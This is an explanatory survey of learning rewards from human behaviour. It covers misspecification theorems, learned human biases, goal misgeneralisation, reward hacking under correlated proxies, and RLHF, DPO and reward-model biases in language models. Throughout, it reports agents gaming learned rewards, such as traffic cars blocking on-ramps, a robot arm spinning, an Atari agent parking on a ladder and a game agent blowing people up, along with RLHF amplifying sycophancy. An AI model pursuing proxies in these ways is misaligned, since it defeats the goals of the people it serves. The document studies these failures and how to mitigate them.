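A model could predict people correctly in every possible situation and still be wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a long-term smoker, Bob, who would go on smoking even if a treatment for his addiction always worked. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour very well, but most people would reject it because of what they know about addiction, and would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans note that several writers have suggested relying on the choices people make after careful reflection. Turning that into a safe and workable algorithm remains difficult.

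### Which mistakes about people are harmless

Every model of people is partly wrong, so it matters how much error reward learning can tolerate. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors are harmless, assuming unlimited data. They count an error as harmless if the learned reward still has the same best policies as the true reward or, under a stricter test, if it still ranks all policies in the same order.

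A learner that assumes people choose perfectly tolerates no error, but one that uses the Boltzmann-rational model still finds the best policies as long as people take every action occasionally and, in each situation, take the best actions most often. For example, someone who does the best thing nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula, but the learner would still find the best policy.

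Under the stricter requirement, the learner can be wrong only about the value of β. Suppose a person picks path A over path B 88 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers that A is worth 2 more than B, while one that assumes β = 2 infers that it is worth 1 more. The second learner's other estimated differences are also half as large, so both learners rank everything in the same order.

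That seems to conflict with the experiments of Ghosal and colleagues, in which a badly chosen β made learning much worse. But a learner with limited data sees too few choices for their frequencies to settle, and a high β makes it treat one slip as strong evidence. The simulated people in those experiments also had biases, not just noise. A wrong β matters too when a learner combines several kinds of feedback, as in the earlier clumsy joystick example.

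A method that tolerates random errors can still fail when the errors are biased. The guarantee for the Boltzmann-rational model holds only if people choose the best action more often than any other, so it does not cover the low-seated coffee drinker, who most often chooses a height that is ten centimetres wrong.

If the learned reward must have exactly the right best policies, none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about how actions affect the world. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, contrary to what they had presumed a year earlier.

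### How small mistakes can become large ones

To tell small errors from large ones, a researcher needs a measure of distance between reward functions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, removes differences that don't affect how policies are ranked, then compares what is left. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing what anyone should do, while a very small reward and its negative have almost the same numbers but rank everything in opposite orders. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated.

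The example of the cup and the sink shows why any error in the discount factor, however small, can have serious effects by this measure. Reward C below is another version of reward A, made by the same kind of shaping but with a larger shift in the opposite direction.

| | Reward A | Reward C |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet to sink | 1 | −89 |
| Sink to table | 6 | 106 |
| Route by the sink, discount factor 0.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
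| Route by the sink, discount factor 0.89 | 6.34 | 5.34 |
| Direct route | 6 | 6 |

A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 treats rewards A and C as interchangeable. If the true factor is 0.89, the route by the sink is still better under reward A, but the direct route is better under reward C. A smaller error would need a larger shift to produce the same disagreement, but the shift can be arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate proved that if the learner's discount factor is wrong at all, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

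They proved the same for wrong beliefs about how the world works. Someone who values coffee at 102 and tea at −98, and believes the vending machine is equally likely to deliver either, expects a value of 2 from it, just like the earlier customers. If the machine in fact delivers coffee 51 per cent of the time, its expected value to this person is 4.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be even more misleading. With β = 1, a person picks option A 50.5 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.02 more than option B, and 49.5 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.02 less. An error of one percentage point in the observed frequency is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference. Considering only large rewards doesn't help, because the part of a large reward that affects choices can still be small. Skalse and Abate showed that, for the Boltzmann-rational model and many others, no limit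 on the error in behaviour, however strict, guarantees a distance below 1.

### What the worst case does and does not imply

These theorems concern guarantees, and a guarantee fails if the learner could confuse a single pair of reward functions, even if it would do well with almost every reward that people actually have. Reward C is a strange description of somebody rinsing a cup, and a learner biased towards small numbers would choose reward A. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding contrived rewards might restore some guarantees. It is difficult to exclude them without also excluding the person's true reward.

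The measure also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. Someone who barely prefers A to B loses almost nothing if a robot picks B, yet confusing the two counts as the largest possible error. However, a person who picks A 50.5 per cent of the time may barely prefer it, or may care a great deal and be very bad at choosing. Observing behaviour can't distinguish these cases, because behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the reward.

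Hong and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring result, showing that under additional assumptions, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues compare the rewards' numerical values directly, assume that one reward fits the data best, and leave open whether their main technical condition usually holds. The two results are compatible, because small mistakes in the model of the person don't have to cause large errors in the inferred reward, but a designer can't rule out large errors without assuming something about the person's reward.

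### Learning how people err

If no assumed model of human error is right, a learner might try to infer the errors from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using simulated people in small grid worlds. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, discounted future rewards hyperbolically, or overestimated or underestimated the chance that their movements would succeed. Each type also had a noisy version.

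The learner represents the planner as a neural network that takes in a map and a reward and returns a policy. If the rewards are known, the learner can adjust the network until it reproduces people's behaviour, and it can then use the same technique with the trained network to adjust unknown rewards. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assume either that the learner knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that people plan almost perfectly, in which case the learner starts with a network trained to plan that way.

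The table shows how much of the possible reward a robot would earn if it planned perfectly with the inferred reward, averaged over all the simulated people.

| How the learner treats the planner | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann-rational planning | 79.7% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns it together with the rewards, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
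| Learns it together with the rewards, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without a starting assumption, the learner found combinations of planner and reward that explained the behaviour, but the rewards were useless for choosing actions. A fairly weak normative assumption, that people are nearly rational, raised the result from almost nothing to 86.4 per cent.

Learning the planner had a drawback, because the network could only approximate planning. With simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact planning program reached 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network that learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss far outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their averages over all the simulated people give more support to learning the biases, since the exact program reached only 71.9 per cent. However,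 every learner had 8,000 demonstrations, which is more than any owner of a coffee robot will provide.

Experimenters can plausibly know what people want in some tasks. In a 2020 podcast interview with Rohin Shah, Filan described how economists pay participants in lottery tickets. Two tickets are worth twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected value as they judge it, so the experimenter knows the reward and can attribute any remaining odd behaviour to the planner. Shah said in the interview that he had come to see the Boltzmann-rational model as a reasonable default. It gives every action some probability and better actions more, as a model of people should. But he expected it to treat any mistake that people make consistently as something they want.

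More recent work gets its normative assumptions from language models. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) give less weight to answers that a language model classifies as biased. The model has presumably learned many human judgements about bias from text, and these may be the closest thing available to the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. But it will also have learned people's disagreements about those judgements, and it may miss errors that nobody has written about.

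### Errors that reveal preferences

A learner that understands someone's errors may learn more from those errors than from perfect behaviour, as Chan, Critch and Dragan reported in *Human irrationality*, the grid-world study described at the start. An example from Shah and colleagues' experiments suggests how this can happen. A simulated person who discounts hyperbolically, and knows it, takes a long and risky detour around a smaller reward on the way to a large one, because they expect to give in to temptation if they come too close.

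A perfect planner would walk past the small reward, which would reveal only a preference for the large one. A person who takes a detour to avoid the small reward also reveals that it tempts them. But the learner can infer this only if it accounts for the person's bias. If it assumes ordinary noise, it will probably infer that the person dislikes the small reward and would rather take a risk than go near it.

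### Settling for estimates that people can revise

Many systems don't need the true reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an inferred reward only has to help with the imitation when the purpose is to imitate someone, but has to match the person's real preferences when the purpose is to find out what they want. A robot that carries cups falls between these cases. Its estimate has to be good enough for the next cup, and if it isn't, the owner can push the arm again. The guarantee for coactive learning similarly limits how much reward the robot's proposals lose, without requiring the right weights.

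This is a good answer for errors that the owner can notice and undo. It also suggests that a robot should stay uncertain about its estimate. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of human reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. A robot that is too sure of its estimate will also give later corrections too little weight.

Revision does not remove a bias that the corrections share. If the robot carries the cup at 20 centimetres, the low-seated drinker will push it down to 10 again, and the robot will count this as a successful revision. To correct the bias, the robot would need other evidence, such as a push from the same person standing up, a complaint about a spilt cup or a choice made after more thought, and a reason to give that evidence more weight than the pushes.

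## Why a reward that fits the behaviour can fail in new situations

As in the kitchen with a single table, a reward can fit everything a robot has observed and still fail in a new situation. A simple calculation shows how this happens.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose the coffee robot's owner keeps a laptop on a red mat and wants full cups kept away from the laptop. The robot measures two features of each path: its clearance from the laptop and its clearance from the mat. While the laptop stays on the mat, the two clearances are always equal. If both are x, the reward is

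θ₁x + θ₂x = (θ₁ + θ₂)x

so the owner's corrections can reveal only the sum of the weights. The true weights are (1, 0), but (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and even (3, −2) give every path the same score.

The all-at-once update described earlier would converge to (0.5, 0.5). It starts from (0, 0) and adds the same amount to both weights after every push, because both features change by the same amount. A learner that penalises large weights also reaches these weights, since (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest sum of squares of any pair that adds up to 1.

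One day the owner leaves the laptop on the bare table. The robot can now either cross the mat and stay clear of the laptop, or cross the laptop and stay even further from the mat.

| Path | Clearance from laptop | Clearance from mat | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the mat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Over the laptop | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

The robot carries the coffee over the laptop. A thousand more pushes with the laptop on the mat would not have prevented this, because they would only have made the estimate of the sum more precise. One choice between the two paths in the table would have helped a great deal. If the owner picks the path over the mat, θ₁ must be larger than 1.5 × θ₂, which means θ₁ is above 0.6, since the weights add up to 1.

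### Mistaking means for ends

Something that correlates with a goal is often a step towards it. Someone who wants coffee on the table is pleased to see the robot pick up the cup, although a cup in the robot's hand is no use to them. Steinhardt and Evans' example of a worker who does 99 days of boring work for the sake of the hundredth shows how a learner can mistake the step for the goal and still predict people well. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) worked out how much damage this mistake can do once an agent maximises the reward it has learned.

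In one example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case, an assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second, it should look for healthier ice cream.

The mathematical version separates the reward of a state from its value, which also counts the rewards that a person expects to follow. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1. From there the agent can go straight to the goal, which has a large reward M, and then return to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. For the coffee robot, the three states would be similar to waiting for orders, filling a cup and delivering it.

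With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.19 per step. One that stops in the intermediate state earns −1, the worst possible result. Suppose the learned reward is 90 per cent true reward and 10 per cent value. The table gives each state's value relative to the common state.

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
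| Intermediate | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 20.0 |

The intermediate state has a high value because the goal is only one step away. Under the learned reward, an agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.21 per step, because after each visit to the goal it has to wait a long time for the next one. An agent that stops in the intermediate state earns 0.96 at every step, so the coffee robot would stand beside its owner holding a full cup and never put it down. Stopping there is the best policy under the learned reward but the worst under the true reward.

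With these numbers, a share of value just above 6 per cent is enough to cause the failure. A share of 0.06 per cent is enough when M = 2,000 and ε = 0.0001. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed share, however small, leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough.

They also showed how a learner could end up with such a reward. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they may consider where each clip leaves the agent as well as what happens in it. Standard learning from comparisons assumes they judge only the rewards within the clips. If each clip is a single step and the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value. A person creates the same ambiguity by correcting a robot so that its arm is in a better place to continue.

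Learned rewards have already caused failures of this kind. Marklund and colleagues cite agents that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained on Atari games in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key, and in this set-up the game ended once the player completed the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might similarly keep asking a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, because each success would count as progress and a cured patient would stop coming.

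Rewarding progress can be harmless. In the earlier example of the cup and the sink, the next step cancelled out the extra 9 for going to the sink. In the table above, nothing cancels the bonus, and the agent collects it again at every step. For the bonus to cause harm, the environment must also let the agent reach the goal only rarely and remain in a state that is close to the goal but unrewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues expect many real settings to have both properties, but their proofs cover only the three-state example.

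### High test scores, bad behaviour

Tien and colleagues' experiments show how easily correlations in ordinary training data mislead a reward model. Besides the feeding robot described at the start, they trained one robot arm to reach a target and another to scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program generated the comparisons from the true reward, so they contained no errors.

| Task | Agreement with held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
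|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The failures came from the learned rewards, not from poor training of the policies. In the reaching task, the failed behaviour scored 45.0 under the learned reward, while the successful behaviour scored only 3.4.

It had learned to spin its arm very fast. In the training data, good attempts involved slightly faster movement than bad ones, and the reward model had given speed a small positive weight. That did little harm at ordinary speeds, but a spinning arm can make the speed feature so much larger than it ever was in training that the speed term outweighs the rest of the reward. The same thing happened in the laptop example, where the clearance from the mat rose to 1.5.

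In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses, but the model also received the arm's angles and speeds. The resulting policy improved as the researchers removed more of these irrelevant inputs. Removing inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the model needed.

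Tien and colleagues also added noise to the comparisons using the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, which made fewer than 3 per cent of the labels wrong. Agreement with held-out comparisons stayed high, but the policies became much worse, and models that agreed with 99.5 per cent of comparisons sometimes led to worse behaviour than models that agreed with 98.5 per cent. On states like those in the training data, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect labels, but it was further away on the states that the trained agent went on to visit. The noise made the model more likely to rely on the wrong feature, even though random errors are supposed to cancel out with enough data.

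Hiding relevant information harmed performance the most. When the feeding model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts, compared with 97 per cent when the model had the full information. (The 97 per cent figure is higher than the one in the table because results in this task varied with the training set-up.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts without observing the food, so observing the food was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

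The scratching model had every measurement it needed to work out whether the robot had scratched the itch, but it could not learn to combine them. Its performance improved sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had taken place. This supports the idea behind feature traces, in which people teach a robot one feature at a time.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

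An agent can go wrong in the same way even when its reward is given rather than inferred. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, which matched what the researchers wanted it to do. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles skilfully.

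Running to the right had earned the full reward in every training level, so training never discouraged it. The reward was correct, but two goals fitted the agent's experience equally well. Langosco and colleagues compare this with the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. They call it "goal misgeneralisation" when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

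Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour in the new environment: that it is pursuing some reward, or that it is following a fixed policy that isn't aimed at anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the first explanation is more likely and the agent earns little of the intended reward. In a small grid world, the calculated probability of goal pursuit was 99.99 per cent for a policy that went to the goal's old location and 7 per cent for one that got stuck. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

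In another of their games, the agent uses keys to open chests and is rewarded only for the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. It had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, even though it was never rewarded for them.

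When several goals fit an agent's training, it is hard to predict which one the agent will learn. In one maze, agents learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026) mostly found the opposite in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses and black rings, some with one target and others with two in succession, and then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually had more influence than colour, and crosses more than any other shape.

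The order of training also mattered, because agents kept seeking features of their first target after the researchers retrained them on a second. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second target's new features. For example, an agent retrained from red crosses to black crosses can succeed by still looking for crosses, so it has little need to learn about black.

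These preferences were surprisingly orderly. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and used the Boltzmann-rational model to predict the agent's choices. They correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for about 90 per cent of the pairs of objects they had held back. They also built a simple model that predicts such preferences from an agent's training history. So far this model covers only coloured shapes in small mazes.

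### When optimisation breaks the correlation

In CoinRun, the researchers changed the environment. An agent can also change the situations it faces, by seeking out those where the learned reward is wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it has been hard to define. If any difference between the learned reward (the proxy) and the true reward counted as a flaw, almost every proxy would be flawed. But few people would call it reward hacking if an agent maximised the exact opposite of the true reward, because that isn't a reasonable proxy to begin with.

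*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to ordinary behaviour, which it calls the base policy. A proxy is reasonable if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if an agent that optimises the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

In a traffic simulation, for example, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true goal is to keep journeys short, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary driving, because traffic moves faster when there are no jams. The trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving quickly while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. Ordinary drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so their behaviour did not show that the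 correlation fails when cars do this.

This suggests letting the agent improve on the proxy while keeping it close to ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the base policy and in units of the reward's standard deviation under that policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the base policy. It grows quickly when the agent spends a lot of time in situations that are rare under the base policy.

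Suppose r is 0.8 and ordinary drivers are stationary on a ramp 1 per cent of the time. If the trained cars raise this to 5 per cent and otherwise behave as before, the amount to subtract is 0.24, so a modest gain in the proxy, average speed, guarantees some gain in the true reward. If they raise it to 50 per cent, the amount is 2.95, and even a gain of two standard deviations in the proxy does not guarantee any gain in the true reward.

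The theorem applies only if the agent avoids situations that never occur under the base policy. In the laptop example, the learned reward has a correlation of 1 with the true reward when the laptop is on the mat, so there is nothing to subtract. But the two paths in the table are outside the robot's experience, so the theorem does not cover them.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in several simulations. In one, a program set the level of lockdown during a pandemic, using a proxy reward that ignored political consequences. In another, it gave insulin to people with diabetes, using a proxy that emphasised the cost of insulin. In a simpler one, a robot watered tomatoes and could earn extra proxy reward by standing where all the plants looked wet. The table shows the true reward, in thousands for traffic and blood glucose.

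| Simulation | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy, close to the base policy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone gave worse results than the base policy in every simulation, and adding a penalty for departing from the base policy gave better ones. The gain was small for the pandemic, where a good policy would have to depart a long way from the base policy. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because they are for the best penalty strength, which can't be found without knowing the true reward.

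The measure of closeness matters. Developers of language models usually compare the probabilities of individual actions. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked almost normal by that measure, but over many doses the patient's blood glucose left the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy reaches each situation, which they estimate with a separate network. A similar penalty made behaviour worse when Tien and colleagues tried it with their learned rewards. Tien and colleagues trained the network that detects unfamiliar behaviour once, in advance, and the agent learned to exploit its errors. Laidlaw and colleagues kept retraining theirs as the agent changed.

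Staying close to familiar behaviour works well when the agent causes the change. It is less useful when the owner moves the laptop or buys a breakfast bar, because then every available path is unfamiliar.

### Training in more varied situations

A little variety in training is sometimes enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. More variety was needed in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. They let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the top right corner, and the mouse kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

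Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough to teach the right goal. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 per cent of the possible reward, and training rarely gets close enough to the maximum to correct such a small loss. In two of their three grid worlds, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the mazes required different behaviour for the two goals. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough.

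One remedy is to train the agent for low regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) even in the worst maze. A second program finds mazes where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse goes to the corner and ignores the cheese, its regret is high wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so it trains on more and more of these mazes until it learns to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a result about any policy whose worst-case expected regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible. For any mixture of mazes, including mixtures that never occurred in training, the policy's expected reward is within that same margin of the best policy's.

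Their practical methods only sometimes come close to this ideal. One version keeps a collection of high-regret mazes and trains on them again. A stronger version also creates new mazes by making small changes to these. In the corner maze, both versions learned the right goal when only 1 per cent of mazes separated the goals. Given the exact regret, the stronger version succeeded in all three grid worlds even when that share was as low as 1 in 100,000. In practice, a program has to estimate regret from the best result so far. In the game with keys and chests, these estimates were so poor that the stronger version did worse than ordinary training. If no training maze separates the goals, the method works only if the program's changes can create one that does.

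The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare situations it finds. This was true of CoinRun, but not of rewards that a robot has inferred from corrections. A program could find situations where the laptop is off the mat, but if it calculated regret with the learned weights of (0.5, 0.5), it would find no regret when the robot crossed the laptop. A person would have to identify that path as wrong.

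### Choosing questions that separate the explanations

A robot can ask its owner to compare two behaviours, but it matters which two it picks, because most comparisons reveal nothing about how to divide the weight between laptop and mat. Tien and colleagues let their reward models learn from new comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour over 50 rounds of training, but did not choose the comparisons to distinguish one explanation from another. The models continued to agree with nearly all the test comparisons, and the policies remained poor.

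In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks with misleading features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and becomes still when it stops. An agent that walks to the goal and stops there always ends with still water, so a reward model may learn to reward still water rather than reaching the goal. In the other three, a feature such as the colour of a key is misleading in 90 per cent of training situations and uninformative in the test.

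The IMPEC method uses a neural network that represents how uncertain its weights are. It picks the recorded attempt whose rank would reduce that uncertainty most, then collects comparisons until it has placed the attempt in a ranked list. Placing an attempt among 64 others takes about six comparisons, and its position then shows how it compares with all of them.

With the same number of questions, IMPEC had the highest average return in five of the six tasks. When the agent had to cross a row of lava, it averaged 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning, mainly because IMPEC learned a completely wrong goal less often. The evidence is modest, since there were only five runs per task. All the methods did badly when the agent had to find a particular door. IMPEC may also be sensitive to wrong answers, because one mistake in the ranking affects many of the comparisons derived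 from it.

Choosing questions well helps only if the available examples differ in the relevant features. If every recording shows the laptop on the mat, no comparison between recordings can separate the effect of the laptop from that of the mat. The robot then needs new situations, which people can create by rearranging objects, as in the scene edits that FERRET learns from.

### Keeping several hypotheses

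When a robot cannot ask, it can plan for the worst of the rewards that fit the behaviour, as the robot with the Kalman filter does. Suppose the coffee robot considers every pair of weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1) that adds up to 1. The path over the mat and the path over the laptop are each worth 0 in their worst case. A third path that stays moderately clear of both, with features of (0.4, 0.4), is worth 0.4 whichever weights are right, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes it. This protects the laptop but gives up 0.6 of the reward the robot could have had if it had known the true weights.

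Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply this idea to the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. They assume only that the true reward has some correlation r with the proxy under ordinary behaviour, and they train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits this assumption. In the simulations used by Laidlaw and colleagues, the new agents had better worst-case results than the original ones and earned similar true reward.

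A version that was also given a list of the features that could matter did even better against the worst combination of those features. It lost some of this advantage when the true reward depended on features that were not on the list. Liu and colleagues have no principled way to choose r, and they used values from 0.3 to 0.9 in different simulations. They also tested a language model trained on the combined scores of several reward models, but this brought only a limited improvement. Reward models that learn from the same data can make the same mistake, and comparing them will not reveal it.

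On the forum LessWrong, Stuart described a way to generate an alternative hypothesis automatically in a simple game called *Humans*. The player helps people escape by drilling through obstacles, and a yellow bar at the top of the screen grows whenever someone gets out. The player can also blow people up, which makes a large yellow frowning face appear over the bar. A reward model trained on recordings of successful rescues learned to respond mainly to yellow at the top of the screen, so an agent that maximised this reward blew everyone up.

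The program then compared the moments that scored highest under the learned reward with the rescues in the recordings. A classifier could tell them apart immediately, which suggested that something might be wrong. The program trained a second reward model with the agent's high-scoring moments as negative examples, and an agent that followed this reward saved nearly everyone. Agents that maximised the lower of the two rewards did too. Averaging the two rewards gave unstable results, and giving the first double weight gave disastrous ones.

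This procedure treats an unfamiliar success as a probable error, so it could also reject a new and better way of saving people. It also didn't teach the second model to recognise a rescue. A reader who repeated the experiment found that this model still responded to a growing bar when nobody had escaped, and hardly responded to an escape when the bar stayed still. The reader attributed this to the negative examples, which all came from real play, where no one escapes without the bar growing. The reader then edited some frames to show an escape with a motionless bar and labelled them as successes. With as few as 40 of these frames, the model began to respond to escapes, and its response to the bar alone fell from 0.52 to 0.19.

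## Comparisons, edits and written corrections in training language models

Developers of language models also learn a reward from people, because nobody can write a formula for a clear summary or a tactful email. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies mainly on comparisons. Users of writing and coding assistants also correct the output by editing it or saying what is wrong with it. These corrections can mislead a learner in much the same ways as a push on a robot's arm.

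### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model that already answers reasonably well, usually because developers have trained it on answers that people wrote. It then has three steps:

1. People see a prompt with two of the model's answers and choose the better one.
2. A program trains a second neural network, the reward model, to predict these choices. The network takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a number.
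3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

For a prompt x, the reward model r gives the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ as

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, the two-option version of the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1. Training minimises the sum of −log P over all the choices people made, which makes those choices as probable as possible.

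In the last step, the program looks for the language model π that maximises

average reward − k × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the original model, the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it, and k sets the strength of the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known exact solution to this problem, which real training only approximates:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/k)

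Suppose the original model has only two answers to a prompt. It gives A 20 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent of the time, and people prefer A in 60 per cent of comparisons. The reward model fits these choices if A's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With k = 1, training raises the share of A from 20 to 27 per cent. With k = 0.2 the share rises to 65 per cent, and with k = 0.1 to 94 per cent. With a weak penalty, the model therefore gives A almost every time, even though raters only slightly prefer it.

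The method developed between 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents from comparisons, and 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues used all three steps to train InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. The 2017 version counted only the rewards within each clip of behaviour, which can lead a learner to mistake means for ends. Van Roy's *Reward Learning* (2025) describes a later version that also counts the reward expected after each clip ends, so that a program can learn reward and value separately.

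### Training practice in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace how that process changed. By 2024, published recipes had three stages: training on example answers, training on comparisons, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In 2025, DeepSeek centred the training of its R1 model on that last stage. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then have one general model write answers and train it to choose each word as the specialists would.

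Many recipes no longer train a separate reward model on the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the exact solution above to write the reward of an answer as k × log(π/π₀) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

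In some areas, such as mathematics, a program can replace human judgement by comparing an answer with a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that developers increasingly use rubrics for open-ended tasks. A rubric splits quality into separate criteria, another language model scores each one, and a formula combines the scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes rubrics as most useful where partial credit, safety or the quality of an explanation matters. Developers also replace many human comparisons with AI comparisons.

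Learned preferences still influence behaviour that no program can check. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses automatic checkers for logic and code. For other tasks, it uses a reward model trained on preference pairs, with a penalty for overly long answers. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules with two kinds of reward model and adds answers written by human experts as examples of good style.

### What reward models pick up besides quality

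In people's comparisons, better answers also tend to differ from worse ones in length and tone. A reward model can learn these proxies instead of quality, as the feeding robot's reward did with the position of the spoon. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured this in five reward models, four of them close to the best available and one older model based on a network called DeBERTa.

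The test for length used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a long correct answer. The long answers averaged 477 words and the other two fewer than 190. Length should make no difference to how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one. The older model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of equal length, but it usually scored the long correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and penalised correct answers for being long. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

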